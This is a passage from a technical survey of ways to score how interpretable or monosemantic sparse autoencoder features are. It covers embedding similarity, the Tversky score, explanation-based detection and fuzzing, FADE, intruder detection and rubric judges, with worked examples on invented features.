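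The improvement is fragile because the examples for LATE and LONDON don't divide naturally into clusters. Every pair of LATE examples is equally similar, so an algorithm could just as well separate one example from the other nine. LATE's polysemanticity would then be 0.63, which is worse than BANK's. An alternative is to measure how much the average similarity rises within the clusters. The rise is 0.17 for BANK, 0.28 for MIXED, and zero for LATE and LONDON. This measure works better on these four features, but it matched people's judgements less well in the user study.

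Clustering can also separate examples that differ in topic but not in meaning. If five of LATE's ten examples were about trains and five were about library books, its polysemanticity would be 0.71, even though all ten would express the same idea. Before calling a feature polysemantic on this evidence, a researcher should read a few examples from each cluster and check whether the active tokens mean different things.

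### When everything is close together

An embedding model is anisotropic if its vectors mostly point in similar directions. Even unrelated items then have a high cosine similarity, which inflates any score that averages similarities.

Filus and Pokuciński measured this for three vision models on the same dataset. The mean similarity between images was 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 (another vision-language model) and 0.07 for DINOv3 (the successor to DINOv2). When they used each model to compute MS for the same SAEs, CLIP always gave the highest scores and DINOv3 the lowest, so the scores rose with the anisotropy of the embedding model.

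Scores can depend heavily on which model embeds the images. In the appendix of Pach and colleagues' paper, the same CLIP neurons averaged 0.0135 when DINOv2 embedded the images and about 0.48 when a smaller CLIP model did. One set of SAE features from the last layer averaged 0.23 with DINOv2 and 0.62 with the smaller CLIP model. A reader who saw 0.23 in one paper and 0.62 in another could easily conclude that the second SAE was much better, even if both papers had scored the same SAE.

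A simple correction is to treat the mean similarity b of random pairs as the zero point and rescale:

corrected score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

Because the neurons' scores are close to the average over the whole image set, they can be used to estimate b. The two averages for the SAE features then become 0.22 and 0.27. The correction removes most of the difference between them. The rest remains because embedding models also differ in which images they score as similar.

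Anisotropy affects MIS and example embedding scoring less because both subtract one mean similarity from another, so a constant added to every cosine cancels out. It can still shrink the differences. This doesn't affect an AUROC, which depends only on order, but it pulls MIS towards 0.5 unless α is refitted for the new similarity function. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced DreamSim with two older similarity functions, the ranking of whole models was hardly any worse, but the scores of individual units agreed less well with people's.

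### Activation sets instead of embeddings

Filus and Pokuciński avoid the embedding model altogether. Their Tversky Monosemanticity Score, named after the psychologist Amos Tversky's theory of similarity, describes each image by the SAE features that are active on it:

1. Count a feature as active on an image if its activation is above its mean activation in the training data. Let B be the set of features active on an image.
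2. For the feature being scored, collect the images on which it is active and draw up to 1,000 pairs of them.
3. For each pair, divide the number of features that both images share by the number active on at least one of them.
4. Average over the pairs.

The ratio in step 3 is |B₁ ∩ B₂| / |B₁ ∪ B₂|, known as the Jaccard index. Tversky's general formula has separate weights for the features found only in the first image and only in the second, and Filus and Pokuciński set both to 1. The reasoning behind the ratio is that a feature for bird wings should often be active alongside features for beaks and feathers, while the features active alongside a polysemantic feature should vary more.

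They tested 18 SAEs on each of the three vision models. When each model embedded the images for its own SAEs, MS ranked CLIP first in all 18 configurations. The Tversky score ranked CLIP first in 13 and BLIP2 first in 5, with much smaller gaps between the models. On DINOv3, where anisotropy is low, the two scores mostly agreed, and their correlation across features was above 0.75 for 16 of the 18 SAEs. On CLIP, the correlation ranged from 0.22 to 0.90. Where the scores disagreed, the Tversky score sometimes looked more sensible. For example, one DINOv3 feature responded to a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food. MS ranked it above a feature for islands and musical instruments, while the Tversky score ranked it below.

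To test whether the scores predict anything useful, the researchers trained a simple classifier to recognize image classes from the SAE features, removed the features that mattered most for one class, and measured the loss of accuracy on that class. They correlated this loss with each SAE's average score. When they removed four features, the correlation on CLIP was 0.86 for the Tversky score and 0.65 for MS. On DINOv3, it was 0.88 for Tversky and 0.89 for MS. When they removed 16 or more features from the CLIP SAEs, neither correlation was statistically significant.

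This supports the claim that the Tversky score is less affected by anisotropy, but part of the correlation may come from the number of features each SAE allows to be active. Two images in step 2 always share at least the feature being scored. If each has ten active features and they share no others, the index is 1/19, or about 0.05. With 64 active features it is 1/127, or 0.008. The score therefore has a higher minimum in sparser SAEs. This could contribute to the correlation because typical values are low (the average for one DINOv3 SAE was 0.084), and because deleting a few features also tended to do more damage in the sparser SAEs. Comparing SAEs with the same number of active features would separate the two explanations.

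The evidence is also narrow because all the tests used Mini-ImageNet, a small set of natural photographs with 100 classes, and none compared the scores with human ratings. Features that are often active together for uninteresting reasons could raise the score, so Filus and Pokuciński suggest checking how much the embeddings of a feature's images vary, which reintroduces the need for an embedding model.

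The method also doesn't solve the problem with LATE. A shared context raises the score, but an idea that occurs in ten different contexts will have different features active around it each time. On text, the method would probably score BANK above LATE for the same reason that the embedding scores do.

### Choices to report

Four choices can change an embedding score without any change in the features:

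- The embedding model, with its exact version. A paper should also say whether it is the model on which the SAE was trained. Alfasi and colleagues took similarities from the very vectors that their SAE had learned to rebuild, and tuned the SAE to maximize MS, so their scores are not an independent check.
- The window, meaning how much text around the active token, or how much of the image, goes into the embedding. A longer passage gives the topic more influence. Dreyer and colleagues crop their images to the relevant region, while Pach and colleagues embed whole images.
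- The selection and weighting of examples. Averages over the strongest 20 images, over a single decile and over a whole dataset weighted by activation answer different questions. The number of examples with a weight above zero belongs here too.
- The mean similarity of random pairs from the same dataset, embedded in the same way. An MS of 0.5 is close to this baseline for CLIP on ImageNet and far above it for DINOv2. The baseline also depends on the data, since random pairs from a collection of dog photographs will be more alike than random pairs from ImageNet.

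## Scores from how well a written explanation predicts the feature

LATE does badly on embedding scores because its ten texts have only an idea in common. A language model can put that idea into words, such as "expressions for being overdue". This explanation predicts that the feature will be active on such expressions in new text and inactive elsewhere. Explanation-based scores measure how well the prediction holds, using a second language model in place of a human reader.

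### From activations to an explanation

Several later benchmarks follow the pipeline that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*:

1. Run the model over a large sample of text and record where each feature is active. They used 10 million tokens of web text, in passages of 256 tokens.
2. For each feature, sample 40 activating examples of 32 tokens each.
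3. Show these to an explainer, a language model that writes a short description of what they have in common. The prompt puts the active tokens between double angle brackets and lists their activations.
4. Give the description to a scorer, a language model that has to predict where the feature is active in other passages. Compare its predictions with the real activations.

The choice of text in step 1 affects which features get a score. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, 15% were never active in the sample, and 30% were active no more than 200 times. With text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% were never active. The short examples in step 2 also disadvantage features that depend on long passages.

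### Simulation

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) introduced the first score of this kind. GPT-4 explained each neuron in GPT-2 and then simulated the neuron from that explanation. OpenAI released the results for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied the method to SAEs. They showed GPT-4 five fragments of text on which a feature was highly active, with activations rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10. GPT-3.5 then read the explanation and predicted an activation for every token in ten other fragments, five highly activating and five random. The score is the correlation between the simulated activations sᵢ and the real ones aᵢ:

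r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(aᵢ − ā)²)

where s̄ and ā are the averages over all tokens. It is 1 for a perfect simulation and about 0 for a useless one.

This test favors explanations that are too broad. A 2024 post by EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". "The word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. For a feature that activates rarely and always at the same strength, r is close to √(precision × recall). Precision is the share of predicted tokens that are active, and recall is the share of active tokens that the simulator predicted.

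Suppose half of the feature's activations follow "don't", and only one in ten occurrences of "stop" in ordinary text activates it. On ordinary text, the narrow explanation would score √(1 × 0.5) = 0.71 and the broad one √(0.1 × 1) = 0.32. But every fragment in the test, even a random one, must contain some activation, and few short fragments contain a second "stop". The broad explanation therefore makes almost no mistakes on the test and scores close to 1, while the narrow one stays at 0.71.

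Cunningham and colleagues found that scores are lower when the test uses only random fragments. They still preferred to mix random fragments with strongly activating ones, because a random sample of 640 tokens is too small to include many strong activations.

### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues wanted to test many more passages, including ones where the feature is inactive. They replaced the token-by-token prediction with a yes/no question, because most of the variation in an SAE feature comes from whether it is active at all.

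In detection, the scorer reads the explanation and five unmarked passages at a time and answers 1 or 0 for each passage. A typical test has 100 activating passages, ten from each decile of activation strength, and 100 random non-activating ones.

In fuzzing, the scorer judges whether every marked token fits the explanation, but the negative items differ between studies. EleutherAI used 70 activating passages per feature, marking the active tokens in 50 and randomly chosen inactive tokens in the other 20. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) used 50 activating passages and 50 random ones. That version is probably easier, because the scorer can reject an unrelated passage by its topic alone.

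The usual summary is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on activating items and the accuracy on non-activating items. Some studies, such as the one by van der Ben and colleagues, report the AUROC instead, so two fuzzing scores may use different items and different formulas.

Fuzzing and detection catch different faults. One feature in Paulo and colleagues' sample was active mostly on "is" in phrases like "this is needed". Its explanation, which described verbs that connect a subject with further details in formal or descriptive writing, scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The scorer recognized the right kind of token when it was marked, but nearly any passage contains such a verb, so the explanation did little to distinguish passages that activated the feature from those that didn't. The explanation of another feature, for web addresses with query parameters, scored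 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, because the simulator also had to guess which part of the address the feature was active on.

The table gives the estimated cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each, at the prices of the time, and the rank correlation with simulation over 800 explanations.

| Method | Cost with Llama 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Correlation with simulation |
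|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 | 0.44 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 | 0.75 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 | – |
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 | – |

The form of simulation that takes less compute needs the model's probabilities for the tokens in the prompt, which providers of the leading closed models did not supply. Fuzzing correlates better with simulation than detection does because fuzzing and simulation both depend on picking out the right tokens. Since simulation is biased, detection's lower correlation with it doesn't mean detection is a worse method.

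An even cheaper option treats the explanation as a search query. An embedding model compares it with each passage, and the score is the AUROC of the similarities. The method costs about $50 per 100,000 features, but its scores correlate at only 0.28 with simulation scores. Paulo and colleagues suggest it for quick experiments and for roughly separating good explanations from bad ones.

For features from the 131,000-feature SAE, the median score was 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, and the middle half of fuzzing scores ran from 0.67 to 0.86. For comparison, explanations assigned to the wrong features scored 0.51 on both. An SAE with random weights scored 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, and the model's own neurons scored 0.62 and 0.59 when only the 32 most active neurons on each token were counted.

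### The 71% baseline in SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, combine eight evaluations of SAEs. The one for interpretability is a form of detection, with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as explainer and scorer. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, spell out the scheme. For each feature they draw 29 windows of 21 tokens and divide them as follows:

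| Type of window | Used to write the explanation | Used to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Highest activation | 10 | 2 |
| Sampled in proportion to activation | 5 | 2 |
| Random | 0 | 10 |

The scorer receives the 14 held-out windows in random order, without marks, and lists those it predicts will activate the feature, or answers "None". A window counts as activating if its strongest activation is above 1% of the highest value in the top windows. The score is accuracy, the share of the 14 windows that the scorer classifies correctly.

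If no random window activates the feature, a scorer that answers "None" every time gets 10 of the 14 windows right, an accuracy of 0.71. A score of 0.80 is therefore only 30% of the way from this baseline to a perfect score. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by computing accuracy separately for the activating windows and the others, then averaging the two. Answering "None" every time gets 0% of the activating windows right and 100% of the others, for a score of 0.5. Any other constant answer also scores 0.5, whatever the mix of windows. A scorer that finds two of the four activating windows and raises no false alarms would get 0.86 on plain accuracy and 0.75 on balanced accuracy.

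The 71% also varies, since random windows sometimes activate the feature. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 features and its activations are spread evenly over features and tokens. With 50 active features per token, a random window would activate a given feature about 6% of the time, and answering "None" would score 0.67. With 820, it would do so about 66% of the time, and "None" would score 0.24. Real activations are more clustered, but a cautious scorer would still do worse on the denser SAE even if its features were equally clear. This may partly explain why sparser SAEs tend to score higher on SAEBench's interpretability test.

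Anyone who recomputes these results with balanced accuracy should add more activating windows. With only four, each one changes a feature's score by 0.125.

### A perfect score for two meanings

The four invented features illustrate what detection can establish. The table assumes that the scorer is competent and that the non-activating texts are unrelated to any of the explanations.

| Feature | Explanation | Activating texts correct | Non-activating texts correct | Balanced accuracy |
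|---|---|---|---|---|
| LATE | expressions for being overdue | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1.0 |
| LONDON | the word "London" | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1.0 |
| BANK | the word "bank" | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1.0 |
| BANK | financial institutions | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.75 |
| MIXED | chess | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.75 |
| MIXED | chess or cooking | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1.0 |

LATE gets a perfect score with this method, although it tied with MIXED on token entropy and came last on embedding similarity. But MIXED also gets a perfect score if its explanation gives both of its meanings, joined by "or". A perfect score therefore shows that a feature is predictable, but not that it has only one meaning. Testing on held-out text doesn't change this, because both meanings appear there as well.

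Explanations of real features can score high even when the feature is polysemantic or follows a string of letters. Given only the strongest examples of one feature, Paulo and colleagues' explainer described it as responding to buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. That explanation scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Given examples from the whole range of activation, the explainer wrote that the feature responds to buffers, zones and cushions, or to colloquialisms ("buff, buffs, or Buffy", the last being the television series). This explanation scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection. It describes the feature better, but its higher score is evidence that the feature is polysemantic or follows a string of letters. Among the first five SAE features that Cunningham and colleagues list, the highest simulation score (0.57) went to one described as activating on "the number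 '5'" and, more weakly, on personal names and some nouns.

Researchers who want to measure monosemanticity need a separate penalty for explanations that list several interpretations. Paulo and colleagues instruct the explainer "Do not make lists of possible interpretations", but it evidently still does so sometimes. They also note that current scores don't account for an explanation's length, and they intend to favor shorter ones. A length penalty would hardly help with MIXED, since "chess or cooking" is shorter than "expressions for being overdue".

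*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) puts the penalty into the instructions for a language-model judge. The judge accepts a list only if its terms describe a single property of the marked text. If the terms combine different meanings, the judge must give a low rating, even when every example matches one of the listed words. It must also reject a feature whose marked words have unrelated meanings in similar surroundings. These instructions should separate MIXED from LATE, and they might flag BANK if the judge compares the senses of the word. However, the result then depends on what the judge counts as one meaning, and a prediction test was supposed to make that judgment unnecessary.

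A simpler check is to score each half of an either-or explanation alone. "Chess" and "cooking" each get 0.75, so combining them with "or" adds 0.25. A large gain means that the halves cover different examples. "Late or delayed" would also show a gain on LATE, so the check can only flag features, and a person must decide whether the halves belong together. The check misses BANK because the explanation "the word bank" has no halves to score separately.

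### Separating the faults with FADE

A low score can be the fault of the feature, the explainer or the scorer. The feature may follow no pattern, the explainer may have missed the pattern, or the scorer may have failed to apply a good description. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use four measures to narrow this down:

- **Clarity.** A language model writes new texts from the description. The score compares the feature's activations on these with its activations on random natural texts.
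- **Responsiveness.** A language model rates natural texts, drawn from different levels of activation, for whether the concept is absent, partly present or clearly present. After discarding the middle group, the score compares activations on the other two.
- **Purity.** This uses the same rated texts but asks whether the strongest activations all belong to the concept.
- **Faithfulness.** The researchers amplify or reverse the feature while the model generates text, and measure how much more often the concept appears than when the feature is switched off.

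Clarity and responsiveness both equal |2 × AUROC − 1|, so chance is 0 instead of 0.5. Purity is average precision. To compute it, sort the texts by activation and lower a threshold step by step. At each step j, find the precision pⱼ (the share of texts above the threshold that contain the concept) and the recall rⱼ (the share of all concept texts that are above it). Then

purity = Σ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) · pⱼ

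For MIXED with the explanation "chess", newly written chess texts would all activate the feature, so clarity is 1. Any threshold that includes the five chess texts also includes the five recipes, so purity is 0.5. Together, these scores show that the feature responds to chess but also to other content, which a single balanced accuracy of 0.75 would not show.

Puri and colleagues illustrate four such combinations with real features:

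| Pattern of scores | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Low clarity, high responsiveness and purity | The description is close but too imprecise, as when "belt" describes a feature for having something "under one's belt" |
| Lower clarity and purity | The feature reacts strongly to the described word, "each", but also to many unrelated ones |
| Low purity, although the description fits the main concept | The feature is polysemantic |
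| Low responsiveness and purity | The description is too broad |

These diagnoses aren't certain. LATE has one meaning, but it would also have low purity if the explainer had described it as "late trains". High purity doesn't prove that a feature has a single meaning either. The description "chess or cooking" raises the purity of MIXED to 1. Puri and colleagues deliberately allow this in their framework, where a feature may encode entirely unrelated topics as long as the description covers all of them.

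Purity did reveal a weakness in simulation scoring. The researchers examined published descriptions of neurons in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, written by an explainer model that another team had fine-tuned for high simulation scores. The 10% of neurons with the highest simulation scores did only slightly better than the rest of the sample on clarity and responsiveness, and did worse on purity.

The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison between SAEs. Paulo and colleagues found that a larger dictionary scored higher on fuzzing and detection, and Karvonen and colleagues saw the same trend in SAEBench. In FADE, features from a dictionary of about 65,000 scored lower on all four measures than features from a dictionary of 16,000, and clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.46. Features in larger dictionaries tend to be narrower. A rough description is probably enough to distinguish text that activates a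 narrow feature from random text, but texts written from that description will often fail to activate the feature.

### Which explainer and which scorer

The way to find out whether the explainer or the scorer is at fault is to change one and keep the other fixed.

Replacing a very small explainer model with a larger one raises scores considerably. Using the same evaluation and type of features, Puri and colleagues measured an average purity of 0.35 for descriptions by a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, 0.66 for one with 8 billion and 0.73 for GPT-4o. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, the median fuzzing score was 0.70 for explanations by the 8-billion-parameter model, 0.76 for the 70-billion-parameter one and 0.75 for explanations by a human. Above a certain size, a better explainer may therefore barely raise these scores. In simulation scoring, however, the human's explanations scored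 higher than the 70-billion-parameter model's, at 0.36 against 0.29.

Scorers show a similar pattern. Given identical explanations, the 8-billion-parameter model produced a median score of 0.70 on both fuzzing and detection, while the 70-billion-parameter model produced 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no better than the 70-billion-parameter model on these two tests but did better on simulation, which is harder. Scores from different scorers are therefore not comparable, even for the same SAE. Puri and colleagues found that smaller models had the most trouble with partly present concepts. Even GPT-4o mini agreed with GPT-4o on only 45% of these cases, which supports their decision to discard them.

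If a strong scorer rejects every explanation that strong explainers and people can offer, the feature may have no pattern, or its pattern may be in its effects on the model's output. EleutherAI describes a feature that was active on assorted function words and punctuation but strongly promoted "her", "she" and "herself" as the next word. The explanation "this feature promotes gendered pronouns" is correct, but it would probably score badly on detection, because the scorer would have to work out from the preceding text whether the model was about to produce such a pronoun.

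### Examples and negatives

The choice of examples shown to the explainer affects some individual features' scores much more than the median. Median fuzzing scores were 0.73 for explanations based on the strongest examples, 0.76 for random activating examples and 0.77 for an equal number from each level of activation. The buffer feature's score rose by 0.15 with the wider sample, but another feature's fell by 0.32, from 0.89 to 0.57. That feature's strongest examples led to a good description about food and leftovers, while random ones led to a vague remark about words near prepositions and articles. One remedy is to generate an explanation from each kind of sample, keep the one that scores better, and report its score on fresh passages.

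The test passages need to cover the same range of activation strengths. Explanations based on the strongest examples are less accurate on weaker activations, and Paulo and colleagues note that a test using only the strongest would hide this. The number of examples matters less. Increasing it from 10 to 40 raised the median fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.76, and increasing it to 60 brought no further gain.

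Random negatives are a more serious weakness. Most features are active in less than 0.1% of the text, so a random passage seldom contains anything similar to the text that activates the feature. For the feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the explanation "the word stop" would get a balanced accuracy close to 1 against random passages. The same explanation would get 0.5 if every negative contained "stop" in some other phrase. Random negatives therefore don't test whether the explanation captures the context, while negatives that contain "stop" do.

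One source of hard negatives is text that activates a similar feature. EleutherAI looked for features whose decoder directions had a high cosine similarity, but the first attempt did not fully account for features that are active together, in which case the supposed negative may be a positive. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) builds a score from this idea, called discrimination:

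1. For the feature being scored, find the features that are most often active on the same texts, using the Jaccard index.
2. For each of these, sample pairs of texts, one positive for the scored feature and one negative that comes from the similar feature.
3. Ask a judge how well the explanation fits each text.
4. The score is the share of pairs in which the positive text fits better, averaged over the similar features.

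The same paper suggests dividing an explanation's detection score by the number of features that share the explanation, which is cheaper because it needs no new judgements. An explanation with a score of 0.9 that applies to three features would drop to 0.3. This penalizes vague labels, but also accurate ones if the SAE has learned several features for the same thing. Discrimination is the better test if there is money for the extra calls. Neither method penalizes the explanation "chess or cooking", which can be both precise and unique to MIXED.

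Van der Ben and colleagues found that other choices in the pipeline can change scores substantially. Structural cues in the test items may also let a scorer succeed without using the explanation, a problem that *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) investigates.

### Do well-explained features steer better?

Researchers want interpretable features partly for steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations to push its output towards a concept. Wang and colleagues tested whether explanation scores predict how well steering works. They trained 90 SAEs across three language models, five architectures and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, they averaged the SAEBench scores of 100 features. They then steered with those features and had a language model rate the output from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency.

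The rankings of SAEs by explanation score and by steering performance agreed only weakly. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Assuming no ties, the SAE with the better explanation score was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs.

Even this may overstate the connection, since sparsity can affect both scores. Within groups of SAEs with similar sparsity, tau averaged 0.17, with a confidence interval that included zero. Tau was 0.54 for the sparsest group and −0.22 for the second densest. The baseline for plain accuracy shifts, which makes the explanation scores of dense SAEs hard to interpret, so the low tau values for the dense groups may partly reflect poor measurement.

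Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token when amplified. Steering scores at least doubled in all three models, and tau fell to −0.07. The researchers conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the features that steer best. However, the second tau compares explanation scores with each SAE's percentage improvement, not with its final steering score. This weakens the evidence, because an SAE that steered well from the start has less room for a large percentage gain.

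Results for individual features also suggest that predicting activations and predicting effects are different tasks. Paulo and colleagues wrote a second set of explanations from the tokens that each feature promotes. They scored each explanation by how much its probability under a language model rose when the model was given text generated with the feature amplified. In a late layer of Gemma 2 9B, this intervention score correlated slightly negatively with the fuzzing score of the feature's ordinary explanation. Puri and colleagues compared two types of description for the same kind of SAE feature. Lists of promoted words scored 0.29 for faithfulness and 0.38 for clarity, while descriptions based on activating examples scored 0.21 and 0.57. Explanations used for steering are therefore better written from a feature's outputs and tested on them.

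## Language-model judges that need no written explanation

Explanation-based scoring can underrate a good feature because its explanation is bad. Paulo and Belrose avoid this by dropping the explanation and showing a language model the activating examples. Their first, practical argument is that writing an explanation requires choices about the prompt, the explainer and the examples it sees. Each choice can change the score while the feature stays the same, as happened with the buffer feature.

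Their second argument is that a feature can be interpretable even if no short sentence describes it well. A feature that tracked a writer's tone, for example, might get a poor explanation score even if people could reliably recognize its examples.

These judges give each feature a score but no label, so anyone who wants to search a dictionary for features about a particular topic still has to write descriptions and test them.

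### Intruder detection

Intruder detection adapts the word intrusion task to whole passages:

1. Pick one of the ten deciles of the feature's activation strength at random. Sample four activating examples from it, each 32 tokens long.
2. Add an intruder, a passage of the same length that activates other features but not this one.
3. Mark the active tokens in the four activating examples with double angle brackets. In the intruder, mark randomly chosen tokens, as many as the activating examples have on average (rounded down), so that the amount of marking doesn't give it away.
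4. Show a language model the five passages as a numbered list, after a few worked examples on invented data, and ask for the number of the intruder.
5. Repeat with new draws. The score is the share of correct answers, averaged over the deciles.

Guessing gives 20%. The test uses passages instead of single words because many features are active on several tokens in the same passage.

Paulo and Belrose first did the task themselves, on 56 features from their SmolLM2 SAEs. They found the intruder 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time in the highest activation deciles. A third of the features scored over 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Accuracy was up to 20% higher in the strongest decile than in the weakest, where it was still well above chance. For the most interpretable features, accuracy stayed above 75% even in the low deciles, so their weak activations are not just noise.

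Almost any passage activates some feature, so the intruder is close to a random passage. This makes the test easy in the same way that random negatives make detection easy. For the "stop" feature, a judge could find the intruder by looking for the passage in which "stop" isn't marked, without noticing what comes before the word.

### Are features simply on or off?

In a variant of the test, all five passages activate the feature, but one, the intruder, comes from a different decile of activation strength. If a feature had a single meaning and was either on or off, its strength would carry no information, and accuracy would be about 20% for every pair of deciles. If strength expressed a degree, as in a feature for how angry a text is, distant deciles would be easier to tell apart than close ones, regardless of which of the two supplied the intruder.

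With Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy reached 51% when four passages came from the strongest decile and the intruder from the weakest. When the deciles were swapped, accuracy was about 13%, worse than guessing. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most features cannot be both binary and monosemantic.

An accuracy of 13% means the judge tends to pick one of the four weak passages. This is probably because the strong passage shows the feature's pattern most clearly, so the judge rejects whichever weak passage resembles it least. The asymmetry may therefore reflect the judge's strategy as much as the features.

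The average also doesn't support the word "most". The judge would score 51% if it could always tell the two deciles apart for 39% of the features and guessed on the rest. A safer conclusion is that a substantial share of features look different at different strengths.

### Two meanings in an intruder test

MIXED has five chess texts and five recipes, all with activation 1, so deciles don't matter. There are 210 equally likely ways to draw four of the ten. Suppose the judge looks only for a shared topic and the intruder is about neither chess nor cooking.

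| The four activating texts | Draws | What the judge sees | Expected correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from one topic | 10 | Only the intruder stands alone | 10 |
| Three from one topic, one from the other | 100 | The single text and the intruder both stand alone, so the judge guesses | 50 |
| Two from each topic | 100 | Only the intruder has no partner | 100 |
| Total | 210 | | 160 (76%) |

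The test therefore only partly penalizes a feature for having two meanings. With many examples, a feature with two equally common meanings scores 75%, and one with three scores 56%. If the second of two meanings accounts for one example in ten, the score is 85%. Paulo and Belrose sort features into five bins. MIXED would fall in the second-highest bin, and the feature with the rare second meaning would fall in the highest.

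BANK may avoid the penalty entirely, because a judge who notices that " bank" is marked in four passages will always find the fifth. For LATE, the judge must consider more than topics, because comparing topics alone would be guessing.

Drawing all four examples from one decile can also hide a feature's second meaning. If MIXED were strongly active on chess and weakly active on recipes, most tests would contain only one of the two topics, and the score would be close to 100%. The variant with an intruder from another decile might reveal the second topic, so it is worth running before calling a high-scoring feature monosemantic.

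### Ratings on a rubric

A single prompt can replace the repeated tests if the judge rates the examples directly. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, show GPT-4o a feature's active tokens with their activations and contexts, and ask for a score from 1 to 5:

- 5: a clear pattern that every example fits
- 4: a clear pattern with one or two exceptions
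- 3: a clear pattern overall, but with quite a few exceptions
- 2: a broad theme without much structure
- 1: no pattern

The prompt labels this a monosemanticity score, but the rubric measures only how consistently the examples fit a pattern. It has no score for examples that fit two clear patterns, so a judge could reasonably give MIXED a 2 (a loose theme of pastimes), a 3 (chess, with five exceptions) or a 5 (chess or cooking).

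Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, use the same five levels but ask the judge for a one-sentence description and a trigger type before the score. The description partly brings back the written explanation, although no second model tests it. The trigger type can be a word and its variants, a concept expressed in different words, a contextual pattern, or a token-level pattern or noise. It would distinguish BANK from LATE, which could both score 5.

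Both papers first filter the features, keeping only contexts in which the activation exceeds 15 and only features with at least four such contexts. Of ScopeSAE's 16,384 features, 5,319 passed. The papers call these interpretable features, but the filter checks only how strongly and how often they are active. Shi and colleagues found that a higher threshold leaves fewer features and raises their scores, so the averages probably describe the clearer part of each dictionary. They also keep only the two strongest contexts for each active token. If they count contexts after that step, a feature like BANK, with one token ID, would be removed before the judge scored it.

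The two papers disagree about how much RouteSAE improves the score. Shi and colleagues compared RouteSAE, which chooses a layer of the model for each token, with a TopK SAE, which works on one layer and keeps only the k strongest activations per token. RouteSAE scored above 4.4 at every k they tested, while the TopK SAE fell from over 4.0 at k = 48 to about 3.7 at k = 72. Zeng and colleagues retrained both designs on the same language model and, at k = 64, got 4.25 for RouteSAE and 4.15 for the TopK SAE.

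The revised prompt may explain some of the difference, but the SAEs also differed. In the second study, RouteSAE chose the same layer for 99.4% of tokens, whereas Shi and colleagues had found its choices spread over shallow and deep layers. Sampling error matters too, since each average covers only 100 features. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 0.14, which is more than the gap of 0.10. ScopeSAE averaged 4.44 and led at every k, so its advantage is less likely to be due to chance.

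A high coherence rating also doesn't show that the rated items represent the whole feature. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, had GPT-5-mini rate sets of concept words, each set describing one direction in CLIP's attention weights. Sets made of the words most similar to a direction were very coherent but reconstructed the direction poorly, because they covered only a narrow part of its content. Rating only a feature's strongest examples carries a similar risk.

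### The largest coherent subset

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, ask the judge for a count instead of a grade:

1. Collect the feature's activating examples. If there are more than ten, sample ten at random, whatever their strength.
2. Find the largest group of examples that share one specific concept, attribute or semantic pattern.
3. Divide the size of that group by the number of examples:

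score = |S_max| / |S|

MIXED scores 0.5, because its largest group is either the five chess texts or the five recipes. Joining the two with "or" doesn't raise the score, since the group must share one category. LATE and LONDON score 1.0. BANK should score 0.5, because the prompt is about the marked token's meaning or function in context, though a judge might still accept the word itself as the category.

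The result depends on how broad a category the judge allows. A judge that accepted "leisure activities" would give MIXED 1.0. Hu and colleagues rule out weak topical links and categories as broad as "entities" or "words", but in the prompt they ask only for a "reasonably specific" category. People then check the model's answers against the stricter criteria and correct those they disagree with. For image-generating models, people do all the scoring. The published scores are therefore partly human judgements, and a fully automated version should include the stricter criteria in the prompt. Hu and colleagues also instruct the judge not to explain its answer. Asking it to name the category and list the members would make mistakes easier to find.

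The score has a minimum above zero, because a single example always forms a group of one. The minimum is 0.1 with ten examples but 0.5 with two, so features that are rarely active can get high scores just because they have few examples.

A score of 0.5 is also ambiguous. A noisy feature with five chess texts and five texts that have nothing in common would get the same score as MIXED. Intruder detection separates the two cases, since the calculation above gives 35% for the noisy feature and 76% for MIXED. The table compares the methods, assuming a judge who recognizes shared words, ideas and topics.

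| Feature | Intruder detection | Largest coherent subset | Rubric rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATE | 100% | 1.0 | 5 |
| LONDON | 100% | 1.0 | 5 |
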